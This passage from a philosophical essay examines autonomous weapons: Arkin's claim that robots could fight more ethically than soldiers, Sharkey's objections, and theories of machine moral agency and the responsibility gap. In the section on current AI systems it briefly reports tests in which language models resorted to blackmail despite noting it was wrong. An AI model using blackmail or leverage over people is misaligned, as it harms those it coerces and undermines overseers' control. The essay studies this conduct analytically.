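Arkin's main evidence about soldiers was a survey that the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team carried out in Iraq in 2006. It was the team's fourth survey of the war and the first to ask about battlefield ethics. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines took part. Arkin listed twelve findings, including these:

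| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for destroying private property unnecessarily | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

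About 10 per cent of respondents said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17 per cent thought that troops should treat every noncombatant as an insurgent. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Respondents with high anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as those with low anger, which supports Arkin's point about emotion.

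Some of these alarming figures cover more than they seem to. The 10 per cent includes people who damaged property unnecessarily as well as people who hit or kicked someone, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. The statement about respect, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, referred to "all noncombatants", so a soldier who respected most of them might still reject it. Some of the people who "did not agree" that they would report a killing may have been unsure. But soldiers have good reasons to keep quiet about their own misconduct, so the true rate of mistreatment could be higher.

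Even if every figure is accurate, the survey shows only that soldiers fall short, not that robots would do better. A soldier who kicks a prisoner does so knowingly, whereas a robot's more likely failure would be to kill a civilian it mistook for a fighter. That is the mistake people most fear from a robot, and a survey of attitudes cannot show how often soldiers make it.

Armies also have remedies that require no new technology. A third of the marines and over a quarter of the soldiers did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made it clear that they must not mistreat noncombatants. The survey team recommended better training in battlefield ethics.

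Some of Arkin's historical evidence fits his argument poorly. He cited S. L. A. Marshall, who reported that only 15 per cent of the 400 American soldiers he studied in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have since questioned Marshall's methods. If his figure is even close to right, many people are reluctant to kill even when the law allows it, and a robot would not share that reluctance.

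### Can a robot recognise a civilian?

In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey (2009) argued that no robot could satisfy the rule of discrimination. Three years later, he wrote that robots lacked adequate sensors, a usable definition of a civilian, and an understanding of what was going on around them.

A camera or heat sensor may show that something is a human being, but little else. Some weapons have a weak form of discrimination. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database of friendly radars, and dives onto the source if it finds no match. It cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school. The American BLU-108 releases four warheads that look for warm objects with the profile of a vehicle. If someone dropped it on a town, it would destroy buses and lorries. Sharkey thought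 that only careful targeting by people kept the BLU-108 within the law, and that this safeguard would disappear once a robot could roam for as long as its fuel lasted.

A programmer can easily write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the instruction is useless unless the program can identify civilians. The 1977 protocol defines civilians as people who are not combatants, and Sharkey found nothing in the laws of war that a programmer could turn into code. This matters less now that engineers train recognition programs on labelled examples, since a program can find a cat in a photograph without being given a definition of one. But civilian status is not visible in the way that a cat is. A farmer and an insurgent may wear the same clothes and carry the same rifle, and the legal difference between them depends on what part each is playing in the war.

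Soldiers deal with such cases by working out what people are doing and what they are likely to do next. Sharkey's examples were children forced to carry empty rifles, and insurgents burying their dead. Arkin's governor made no such judgement about the funeral in the cemetery test.

Recognition also becomes less reliable when fighters are rare. Suppose a program correctly classifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians. In a market with 10 fighters and 990 civilians, it will label about 10 fighters and 50 civilians as targets, so about five in six of its targets will be civilians. On a battlefield with 900 fighters and 100 civilians, the same program will target 855 fighters and 5 civilians. An accuracy figure therefore means very little unless the tester also reports how many fighters and civilians were present.

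Proportionality is even harder, and Sharkey divided it into two problems. The "easy" one is choosing the weapon and aim point that will do the least damage to everything except the target. The US military already had software for this, called Bugsplat. If commanders have decided to strike next to a school with 200 children, such software might reduce the number killed to fifty. The "hard" problem is deciding whether to strike there at all. Someone has to weigh the military advantage against the children's lives, with no common unit for comparing them, and consider whether the target is really there and whether the attack will turn the population against the attackers.

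Arkin's program works only on the easy problem, because it takes the military necessity of the target as given. Arkin confirmed in a later interview that a human assigns it. Sharkey's objection therefore shows that a person still makes the hardest judgement, possibly hours before the robot meets the convoy and the taxi, but it does not show that the program would do its own part badly.

Sharkey expected that machines might achieve some limited discrimination in narrow settings within fifty years. He suspected that human-level discrimination might be beyond any practical amount of computing, but he did not prove this and accepted that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind. Parts of his account of the technology in 2009 are now out of date. For example, he wrote that face recognition did not work on moving people in real time, and it now does.

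### How good is good enough?

People make these mistakes too, as one of Sharkey's own examples shows. In 2002, CIA operators of a Predator drone mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden and launched a missile. It killed three people, later reported to be local men looking for scrap metal. Arkin replies to Sharkey that an autonomous weapon needs to do better than people like these operators, but doesn't need to be perfect.

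Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) adopted the same standard in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research. They imagined a robot entering a building that shelters terrorists just as a girl chasing her ball runs towards the robot. The robot might shoot her, but so might a soldier with adrenaline running high. They suggested that if the robot would probably do no worse than the soldier, that may be good enough until the technology improves. They thought the human standard was fairly low but still very difficult for a machine to reach.

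The answer depends greatly on which soldiers the robot is compared with. A robot could make fewer mistakes than an exhausted, poorly led unit and still make more than a well-trained one. An average can also hide a new type of error, and Sharkey warned that a machine can go wrong in ways that no person would. A robot that never takes revenge but occasionally attacks a school bus might cause fewer unlawful killings than a company of soldiers, but few commanders would want to send it into a town.

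Moshkina and Arkin ran an online survey in 2007 as part of the Army project and reported the results in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. Two-thirds of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, about a third wanted the same standards, and 2 per cent would accept lower ones.

The survey also asked what uses of robots people would accept. Of 517 people who responded, 430 gave answers complete enough to use. Among them, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap, and the remaining 116 counted as the general public. Respondents compared a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including decisions to kill. The questions told them to assume that the robots followed the same rules as soldiers. These are the percentages who agreed or strongly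 agreed that each use was acceptable:

| Use | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over six military roles | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |
| Average over situations that involve taking life | 68% | 56% | 33% |
| Covert operations on home territory | 58% | 46% | 22% |

Acceptance fell sharply as people had less control, except in reconnaissance, where a robot is least likely to use force on civilians. Respondents may have doubted that a robot would follow the rules, or objected to a machine killing even if it did. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

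The percentages also don't represent any country's population. Moshkina and Arkin recruited people through robotics conferences, magazines, newsgroups and Arkin's own web page, and the respondents chose to take part. They also e-mailed 268 American state legislators, and 13 replied. Many of the people who quit the survey did so when the questions about killing began, and the researchers thought discomfort with the subject was the likely reason. If those people were mostly opponents, the true level of acceptance was lower than the table shows.

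A more serious problem with Arkin's comparison is that his best evidence of human failure comes from a type of war in which he would not use the robots. In an interview, *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (Weng, 2017), he said armies should use such systems only in very narrow circumstances, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper. He would restrict them to high-intensity wars between states and keep them out of modern counter-insurgency. But the soldiers and marines in the 2006 survey were fighting an insurgency in Iraq, where they often could not tell who the enemy was. To show that robots would do better in wars between states, he would need to know how soldiers behave in tank battles and similar fighting, where there are fewer civilians to mistreat.

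### Limits on targets and places

John Canning, a chief engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, tried to avoid the problem of recognising civilians. His *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* (2006) proposed that autonomous weapons should attack only weapons. If a commander wanted to kill a person, a human operator would have to take control. The Register (2007) quoted his slogan as "Let machines target other machines, and let men target men."

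Canning's motive was partly financial. At the time, every armed robot had an operator, a practice he called a "performance- and cost-killer" for any force that wanted to use many of them. Under his plan, the robot would first warn an enemy soldier that it was about to destroy his weapon, and might use non-lethal force to separate him from it. The soldier could then drop the weapon and live, or keep using it and risk being killed when the robot destroyed it.

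Canning argued that the United States had already accepted this principle by using systems that target, in his terms, the bow or the arrow but not the archer. The Phalanx gun on warships automatically detects and shoots at incoming missiles. Patriot batteries have an automatic mode because a missile at five times the speed of sound travels about a mile every second. The CAPTOR mine, in service from 1979 to 2000, lay on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine.

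The precedents support Canning's case less than they appear to. A missile in flight is easy to distinguish from a civilian, and it has nobody inside. A submarine has a crew, who will probably die when the torpedo hits, and Canning acknowledged that people may die as a secondary consequence. A rifle is a harder case still, because its owner is usually holding it. In his slides, Canning also recommends that robots under fire "kill the source", which is likely to be a person. This conflicts with Arkin's idea of a robot that doesn't need to fire immediately.

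Lin and colleagues reported Sharkey's objection that a robot may not reliably identify weapons either, and might mistake a child's ice cream cone for one if the child points it at the robot. They concluded that Canning's rule only postpones the problem of discrimination but adds a layer of protection. That seems fair. The rule would make sense for a weapon that attacks radar stations or tanks in open country, but much less on a street where many people own guns.

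In their report, Lin and colleagues also proposed limits on where robots fight. They borrowed the phrase "crawl-walk-run" from a Defense Department plan and called lengthy testing and gradual introduction "a moral minimum". At first, robots might operate only inside a "kill box", an area of heavy fighting where commanders can reasonably presume that civilians have fled. Other options were to have robots guard a fenced perimeter with clear warnings, or carry only non-lethal weapons until they had proved reliable.

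In October 2007, a semi-autonomous cannon belonging to the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. Lin and colleagues had this accident in mind, and they thought more were inevitable because a robot may run on millions of lines of code and no test range can reproduce everything that happens in battle. But they did not think the risks justified halting research.

Even if armed robots are introduced gradually, civilians may still be inside the kill box because they are too old or too ill to leave, or have nowhere to go. They remain civilians whatever the commander presumes. A robot's good record inside the box is also little evidence of how it would behave outside, as the example of the market and the battlefield shows. An army could complete every stage of "crawl" and still have no evidence that its robots were ready to operate in a city.

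### Would wars become easier to start?

In 2008, Peter Asaro asked whether armed robots would lead to more wars, since a government that expects to lose few soldiers has less reason to avoid fighting. Sharkey shared the worry and wrote of rich countries fighting "without risk to their own forces". In a survey by Moshkina and Arkin, 69 per cent of respondents thought robots would make wars easier to start and only 5 per cent thought they would make them harder to start, though they, like anyone answering this question, could only guess.

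Lin and colleagues replied that the objection would apply equally to body armour and battlefield medicine, which also reduce casualties for the side that has them. If reducing casualties were wrong, armies should send soldiers out with primitive weapons and no armour, so that war would be terrible enough to be a true last resort. They called this position counterintuitive at best, and added that rival countries would not follow it.

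The reply shows that protecting soldiers cannot be wrong in itself, but the effect on decisions to go to war could still be large. Armour reduces a country's losses, whereas an all-robot force could reduce them almost to zero, and leaders may respond very differently to that. The objection also applies to remote-controlled drones, which already remove much of the risk to their operators. Autonomy would extend the effect because an army would no longer need an operator for every aircraft, which was the saving Canning wanted.

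This matters for Arkin's claim because he hoped to reduce civilian deaths. If robots halved the unlawful deaths in each war but governments fought three times as many wars of the same size, the total would rise by half, though nobody has good figures for either effect.

### What combat has shown, and what a fair test would measure

Armed forces have used more autonomy since Arkin wrote, but the Turkish broadcaster A News reported in November 2026 that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. It is therefore very hard for outsiders to calculate or check an error rate for autonomous weapons in combat.

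Part of the difficulty is that two kinds of system can produce similar strikes. A decision aid, such as Bugsplat, recommends a target or predicts the damage, and a person then decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon attacks without a person making that decision. If an officer approves a bad recommendation and civilians die, their deaths are evidence about how the program and the officer performed together, but not about what the program would have done alone, since the officer may have rejected many worse recommendations that week. If a drone has an autonomous mode, its wreckage may not show whether that mode was on.

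Arkin, Sharkey, and Lin and colleagues offered no evidence comparing robots with soldiers in the same situations. Arkin had tested his governor only in simulation, and he told Weng that he had never intended the system for the field. His claim that robots would do better is therefore a prediction, as is Sharkey's doubt, but a cautious army would want proof of Arkin's claim before deploying the robots.

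A sound comparison would have to include encounters in which nobody fired. A soldier who decides not to shoot at a speeding car may leave no evidence to investigate, but his restraint is part of his record. Researchers would need to know how often soldiers and robots attacked people they should have spared, and also how often they held back from lawful targets, since a robot that never fired would harm no civilians but be useless to an army. Independent investigators would have to establish who the dead were, because the side that fired may simply count them as fighters. The soldiers and robots would need to operate in similar places, against similar enemies and under similar rules of engagement, and the records would have to show whether a person approved each attack. Canning wanted armed robots to record their sensor data so that an army could prove that an enemy had tricked them. Those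 recordings would also help researchers make this comparison if outsiders could see them.

Testing whether a robot does better than soldiers would take many encounters. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill a civilian in one out of every 1,000 encounters. If a robot gets through *n* independent encounters without doing so, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. They would need around 3,000 encounters without a wrongful killing to show that the robot was probably no worse than the soldiers, and around 6,000 to show that it was at least twice as good. Simulations and exercises could supply some of these, but actors on a training ground are not trying to deceive the robot to stay alive. A major software update could also change the robot's behaviour enough that much of the testing would have to be repeated.

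## Can a machine be a moral agent?

Even a robot that passed such a test would sometimes kill the wrong person. If the robot is a moral agent, meaning a being that can do wrong and be held responsible for it, it might be responsible for the death. Otherwise, either a person is responsible or nobody is. Most people would say a machine obviously cannot stand trial, but philosophers disagree about why, and some have argued that machines much simpler than an armed robot are already moral agents.

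### Judging an agent by what an observer can see

The best-known case for machine moral agency is *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, then both at Oxford. They wanted to discuss the good and harm that machines do without first settling whether machines have minds. They called this "mind-less morality".

They began from the fact that people describe the same thing differently for different purposes. A car's owner may care where it is kept, a mechanic about the engine, and an insurer about the market value. Each set of features is a *level of abstraction*, and Floridi and Sanders held that nobody can say whether something is an agent without choosing one. At the chosen level, an agent must have three properties:

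- **Interactivity:** the agent and its surroundings act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its own state without an outside stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

One of their examples is Menace, a set of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses, which Donald Michie described in 1961. Each of about 300 positions has its own box, and the coloured beads inside stand for possible moves. An operator chooses each of Menace's moves by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead for each move it made. After a draw or a win, the operator adds beads for those moves. For example, if a box holds two red and two blue beads and a red move leads to a loss, removing one red bead cuts the chance of drawing red from a half to a third. After enough games, Menace never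 loses.

Whether Menace is an agent depends on how much of this the observer sees:

| What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | An agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A series of games, and the beads | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Menace has always chosen its moves by drawing a bead at random, and only the contents of its boxes have changed. Anyone who can look in the boxes knows this, but someone who sees only the games concludes that Menace has changed how it chooses its moves.

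Floridi and Sanders considered an agent a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagined two carers, H and W, who monitor patients, make their own decisions and learn from earlier treatments. H kills a patient and W cures one. One carer is human and the other is a machine, but readers cannot tell which from the description, so Floridi and Sanders concluded that both are moral agents.

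That is less alarming than it sounds, because they separated accountability from responsibility. In their usage, an agent is *accountable* for a harm if it is the source of it, and *responsible* only if it also had the right kind of intentions for praise or blame to make sense. A rescue dog that finds a survivor is the source of something good, although to the dog the search is a game. Oedipus killed his father without knowing who he was, so he was the source of an evil but was not to blame for it. A machine can be accountable in the same way, and the proper response to a harmful one is to repair, isolate or delete it.

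Their standard for a morally good machine is also modest, requiring little more than that the machine work well enough. It must keep some measure of its behaviour within a limit that people have set. If an e-mail filter is allowed to misfile 1 per cent of messages, one that misfiles 0.8 per cent is good and one that misfiles 1.2 per cent is bad. They also said that a commercial version of Menace would behave unethically if it kept losing after a fair learning period, because that might ruin the game's sales.

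The levels of abstraction cause a more serious problem. If Menace stops being an agent when someone looks inside the boxes, then a weapon may be an agent to the villagers it attacks but not to the company that can read its software. The company could even make the weapon more of an agent by keeping the code secret, though secrecy should not affect who is to blame. Floridi and Sanders thought some levels were better than others, and said people could compare them by how well they serve a purpose. But if the purpose is to assign blame, the company's level seems at least as suitable as the villagers'.

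### Sullins's three questions

A harder test came from the American philosopher John Sullins. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, proposed asking three questions about a robot, and counted it as a moral agent if the answer to all of them is yes:

- **Is it significantly autonomous?** He meant only that nobody else is directly controlling it, which rules out remote-controlled drones.
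- **Is its behaviour intentional?** It is enough that people cannot explain what the robot does without ascribing to it some intention to do good or harm.
- **Is it in a position of responsibility?** Its behaviour must make sense only on the assumption that it has a duty to someone, as a nurse has to a patient.

Sullins argued that a robot does not need consciousness, or even real beliefs, to be a moral agent. He compared robots to guide dogs, since people praise both the trainer and the dog for helping a blind person. A robot nurse that understood its role in a patient's care could pass all three of his tests, though he said no such machine was available yet.

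Bringsjord, whose logical method for robots appeared earlier, thought that no robot could ever be a moral agent. His laboratory programmed a robot called PERI to hold a globe or drop it, where dropping it represented a wrong act. He argued that PERI could surprise its programmers only if they added a random element, and that a random act is not a free one. Sullins replied that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry shape what people do, so by this standard there may be no human moral agents either. Joseph Nadeau had already argued that an act is free only if the agent has fully reasoned it out. People rarely do this, so he thought that robots running on strict logic would be the first moral agents on Earth.

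Sullins's test also has a weakness. He noted that people easily treat robots as if they were human, so the answer to his second question may depend more on the observer's imagination than on the robot. An engineer may also be able to explain the robot's behaviour without the intention that everyone else attributes to it.

Sullins was cautious about weapons. In a later version of the paper, he compared police and military robots to guard dogs. He argued that the most significant moral decision is whether to own and use one, and that most of the praise or blame belongs to the owners and operators. Arkin had complained that Sullins's view "unnecessarily complicates" the question of who is responsible, but the two would have blamed much the same people for the actions of any armed robot that could be built at the time.

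### Intentions, origins and consciousness

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, defended the opposing view, that computers are "moral entities" but not moral agents. Deborah Johnson, of the University of Virginia, took from standard theories of action five conditions that behaviour must meet before anyone can judge it morally:

1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of these is an intention to act.
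2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The mental states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on someone or something that it can help or harm.

A computer can meet versions of the last four. For example, its internal state may cause it to send a signal that switches off a life-support machine. But Johnson argued that computers do not have mental states and that, even if somebody stretched the word "mental" to cover what happens inside them, computers would still lack an intention that comes from freedom. She imagined two men, John and Jack, with the same beliefs and desires. Both think a woman named Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and can see a gun. John shoots and Jack does not. The difference is that John freely formed an intention to act.

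Johnson admitted that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious". Some computers are also unpredictable, but she said nobody can know whether they are unpredictable in the way that matters morally. That is a good reason to be unsure, but it does not support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents.

The other half of Johnson's argument doesn't depend on free will. Unlike a falling rock, a computer has purposes, which its designers build in and its users put to use. Designer, machine and user act together, and Johnson wanted moral evaluation to cover all three. On this view, a machine is never morally neutral, even though it is not a moral agent.

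Other philosophers have argued that the problem is where machines come from. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argued that even a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs would not be responsible for its acts, because its history as an engineered product would undermine its autonomy. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepted that a machine may choose what it does but excused it because its designers had determined the beliefs and desires behind the choice. Oddly, this excuse would not apply to an identical robot assembled by a freak accident, without a designer, even though the two robots would behave in exactly the same way. Defenders can answer that history matters for people too, since someone whose desires come from brainwashing may be less to blame than someone who developed the same desires in the ordinary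 way.

In *Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), the philosopher Kenneth Himma started from the ordinary concept of moral agency, on which having moral duties means being accountable for one's behavior. Moral agency is usually thought to require two capacities, choosing freely and knowing right from wrong. Himma argued that both presuppose consciousness, meaning inner experience such as feeling pain. Whether a machine could be a moral agent would then depend on whether it could be conscious, which he did not claim to settle.

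Companies are an awkward case for this view because many people think a company can do wrong and be responsible for it, even though it feels nothing. Himma's side can reply that companies consist of conscious people. Some recent philosophical work goes further, arguing that something with no consciousness in it could meet the usual strict criteria for moral agency if it could understand moral reasons and respond to them.

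Himma also disagrees with Floridi and Sanders less than it seems, because they define accountability differently. For Himma, a being is accountable if people may fairly judge it by moral standards, while for Floridi and Sanders it only has to be the source of a good or bad act. A machine could therefore be accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense but not in Himma's.

### Does calling a machine an agent excuse people?

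In 2008, Johnson and the computer scientist Keith Miller warned that some levels of abstraction hide the people who make and use a computer system. They said descriptions of such systems should keep those people in view. Suppose a drone bombs a clinic and a spokesman says that "the system selected the target". That may be true, but it leaves out the officer who sent the drone to a town and the company that tested it only in a desert.

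Floridi and Sanders pointed out that software is written by large teams, uses parts of uncertain origin and is sometimes produced by other programs. They thought it outdated to assume that one could always find a person accountable for it, and proposed holding machines accountable as a solution. This gave some reason to worry, because manufacturers could use the argument to avoid liability.

The reply is that an account of what a machine did need not excuse anyone. Nothing in their definition makes the machine the only accountable party, and they reserved responsibility for beings with intentions. If a guard dog bites a child, saying that the dog did it does not clear the owner. Frances Grodzinsky, Miller and Marty Wolf used the theory's own levels of abstraction to make a similar point. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), they asked whether a program that rewrites itself could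 free its designer from responsibility, and concluded that the designer would still be strongly responsible.

Brey (2014) proposed the less loaded term "moral factors" for the parts of a network that have moral implications, as an alternative to treating artefacts as moral agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of search engines, which influence what people see by how they order results. Brey's term can describe that influence without implying that the search engine has done anything wrong. A spokesman who said "the system was a factor" would also prompt people to ask what the other factors were.

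### A landmine and a learning drone

Johnson tested her account on a landmine that kills a child many years after a war. Neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She applied the same reasoning to a program that breaks into computers, plants a worm and learns better ways of breaking in: "Even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn." People who release a program without knowing what it will do are taking a risk, and she thought they should be careful.

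An armed drone can learn too. Suppose an army uses one to destroy military vehicles, and the drone revises its description of a military vehicle after each mission. It learns that vehicles travelling close together are usually military, so it bombs a line of ambulances.

| Account | The landmine | The learning drone |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Not an agent, since it reacts to pressure but never changes its rules | A moral agent to anyone who sees its missions but not its code |
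| Sullins | Not a moral agent, since nobody needs to ascribe intentions to it | Autonomous, perhaps intentional, probably not in a position of responsibility |
| Johnson | A moral entity that acts together with its designer and the soldiers | The same |
| Himma | Not a moral agent | Not a moral agent unless it is conscious |

The accounts differ most over learning. Floridi and Sanders think learning turns the device into an agent, while Johnson thinks it only makes the device riskier. Johnson's view seems better for assigning blame, because an army that fields a drone knowing that it will rewrite its own target description has chosen to run that risk. But her account understates a difference between the two weapons. The mine's designer knew it would explode under anybody's foot, whereas the drone's designers may never have imagined that it would learn to treat ambulances as targets.

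If the army adds Arkin's governor, so that the drone breaks off attacks near hospitals, the drone will behave more as though it had a duty to civilians. It then comes closer to passing Sullins's third test, so restraint makes it a better candidate for moral agency. Similarly, people expect more of a trained guard dog than of a wolf.

### Current AI systems

Large language models can now work through long tasks on a computer and choose many of the steps themselves. They are interactive and, on most descriptions, autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, but it is less clear whether they are adaptable. Developers usually fix a model's internal settings before releasing it, so talking to it does not permanently change it, though it will still change its approach if a user corrects it. The system appears to adapt if an observer sees only its replies. But like the person who can look into Menace's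 boxes, an observer who knows that the program feeds the earlier conversation back into the model sees a fixed procedure, in this case working on a longer input.

In Anthropic's tests, models resorted to blackmail after noting that it was wrong, which bears on Sullins's question about intention. It is hard to describe what they did without saying they planned it, and a person who behaved that way would clearly deserve blame. But a full account of the models' training might explain the behavior without mentioning intentions. The tests also count somewhat against Courtenage's excuse, because developers do not set a language model's apparent beliefs and desires one by one, and there is no sign that they wanted these models to blackmail anyone.

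Himma's list of capacities includes knowing right from wrong, and the evidence that models can do this is mixed. People rate models' moral advice highly, but the bias towards "no" that Cheung, Maier and Lieder found suggests that some answers depend on the wording of the question rather than its moral content. Developers can probably remove this bias through training. Training would not settle the matter for Johnson, however, because behaviour cannot reveal the freedom she requires. Himma's requirement of consciousness presents a similar difficulty while there is no agreed test for it.

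### Acting, acting morally and deserving blame

People in this debate often treat three questions as one: whether a machine can act, whether it can act morally, and whether anyone can fairly blame it.

The drone acts in the engineer's sense, since it searches, selects and bombs with nobody steering it. Johnson would call this behaviour, not action, because no intention lies behind it. Which word is right makes little difference to keeping people safe from the drone.

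"Acting morally" can mean doing things that are good or bad for others, and the drone does that. It can also mean acting for moral reasons. A drone that turns back because its governor has found a hospital nearby does the right thing, but a stored rule about hospitals may not be a reason the drone itself has. Moor's explicit ethical agents fall between these two meanings, because they use moral considerations in their calculations but need not understand or care about them.

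Sullins reports that Daniel Dennett thought a machine could one day be guilty of murder, but only if it had beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Dennett knew of no machine that did. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that engineers could in future build military robots that respond to criticism and blame without being able to feel pain. Criticising such a robot might well improve it, but that would not show that the robot deserved the criticism. Sparrow's claim that nobody can punish a machine is also about what a machine can deserve.

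The drone that bombed the ambulances does not deserve the blame on any of these accounts, unless it is conscious. Somebody designed it, somebody else bought it, and an officer launched it, but perhaps none of them knew what it had learned.

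## Which human is responsible when an autonomous machine kills?

The drone that bombed the ambulances is imaginary, but machines were killing people by accident long before any machine could learn. On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts because the automatic retrieval system was working badly. Nobody had switched the system off, and one of its one-ton transfer vehicles hit him in the head and killed him. Histories of robotics usually name him as the first person killed by a robot. In 1983 a jury ordered the manufacturer, Litton Industries, to pay his family $10 million. American law on workplace injuries generally stops a family from suing the employer, so the verdict does not settle how much Ford was at fault for letting him climb in while the machine was running.

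Responsibility for the Therac-25 accidents was harder to assign. This radiation therapy machine, made by the Canadian company AECL, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993. One fault occurred when an operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons within about eight seconds. The machine could then fire the much stronger beam used for X-rays directly at the patient. An earlier model had the same software fault, but it also had independent hardware safety locks, which AECL left out of the Therac-25. Operators saw cryptic error messages so often that they were used to pressing a key to continue, and AECL had told hospitals that an overdose was impossible.

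The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used this case in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) to explain how blame gets spread across many people. A programmer wrote the faulty code, managers removed the locks, and operators pressed the key. Each contribution might have been harmless without the others, so each person could blame somebody else. Political theorists already called this the problem of many hands. Nissenbaum described three more barriers to accountability: people treat software bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them. She wanted clear standards of care for programmers and strict liability for defective software, meaning that the producer pays for the harm whether or not anyone was careless.

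### What learning adds

The blame for the Therac-25 may have spread widely, but somebody at AECL could have read the code and found the fault. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that this is no longer possible with machines that learn.

Matthias began from the premise that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose how to act on them. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, so control, and with it responsibility, passes from the maker to the user. Somebody who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody has enough control to be responsible. Matthias imagined a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into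 a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss.

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that resembles the difficult stretches. It still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can fairly reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle took the misleading pictures on Mars, after he had handed over the program. Matthias gave a similar example of lifts that learn the traffic in an office tower. One of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting.

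Matthias did not think control disappears all at once. He went through the main programming techniques of his day and asked what the programmer gives up with each:

| Technique | What the programmer gives up |
|---|---|
| Ordinary program, written line by line | Nothing: anyone can inspect and correct every instruction |
| Expert system of stored facts and rules | Control over the order in which the program applies the rules, though people can still read and correct them |
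| Neural network | The ability to read what the system has learned, which people can only infer by testing it |
| Reinforcement learning during use | A finished product to test, because the system keeps changing and has to make errors in order to improve |
| Genetic programming, in which programs evolve by variation and selection | Authorship of the program itself |
| Autonomous agent, working out of its maker's sight | The chance to notice a fault and step in |

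He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that some of the harm they do is nobody's responsibility.

Two of Matthias's footnotes weaken his argument. In one, he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without a proper warning, even if nobody is responsible for the half-hour wait. This distinction matters greatly for weapons, because most writers who reply to the responsibility gap blame people for fielding the machine, not for the particular thing it did. In the other, he says that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not help assign responsibility, because it does not guarantee against an error. That is a very demanding standard. A parachute maker who knows that one in fifty of its parachutes will fail, and sells them anyway, bears serious responsibility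 even though it cannot tell which ones will fail.

The table also covers a wider range of machines than the argument does. Many recognition systems learn only before delivery and do not change afterward. Nobody can read such a network like a list of rules, but an army can test the version it will use. Matthias's case is strongest for a weapon that keeps learning between missions, as the ambulance drone did.

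### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow's "killer robots" paper of 2007, with its aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers, needs a stronger kind of autonomy than Matthias did. Matthias's lift is merely unpredictable. Sparrow was thinking of a machine that acts for reasons and forms and revises something like its own beliefs and values. It might have killed the prisoners to frighten onlookers, to test its weapons, or to avenge other robots. His argument runs roughly as follows:

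1. A war can be just only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths in it, so it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody to answer.
2. The programmers cannot justly answer for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. Nor can the commanding officer, if the machine chose the target and the officer's orders did not determine the choice.
4. Nor can the machine, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
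5. There is nobody else who could answer.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such a machine in war.

Sparrow supported the first premise by appealing to respect. Killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why it was done. He added the practical point that nobody can prosecute war crimes without being able to find the criminals. The word "typically" in the premise allows for exceptions, since accidents happen in every war and Sparrow accepted that sometimes nobody can justly be blamed. He objected to weapons that make this normal, and he thought this was also part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

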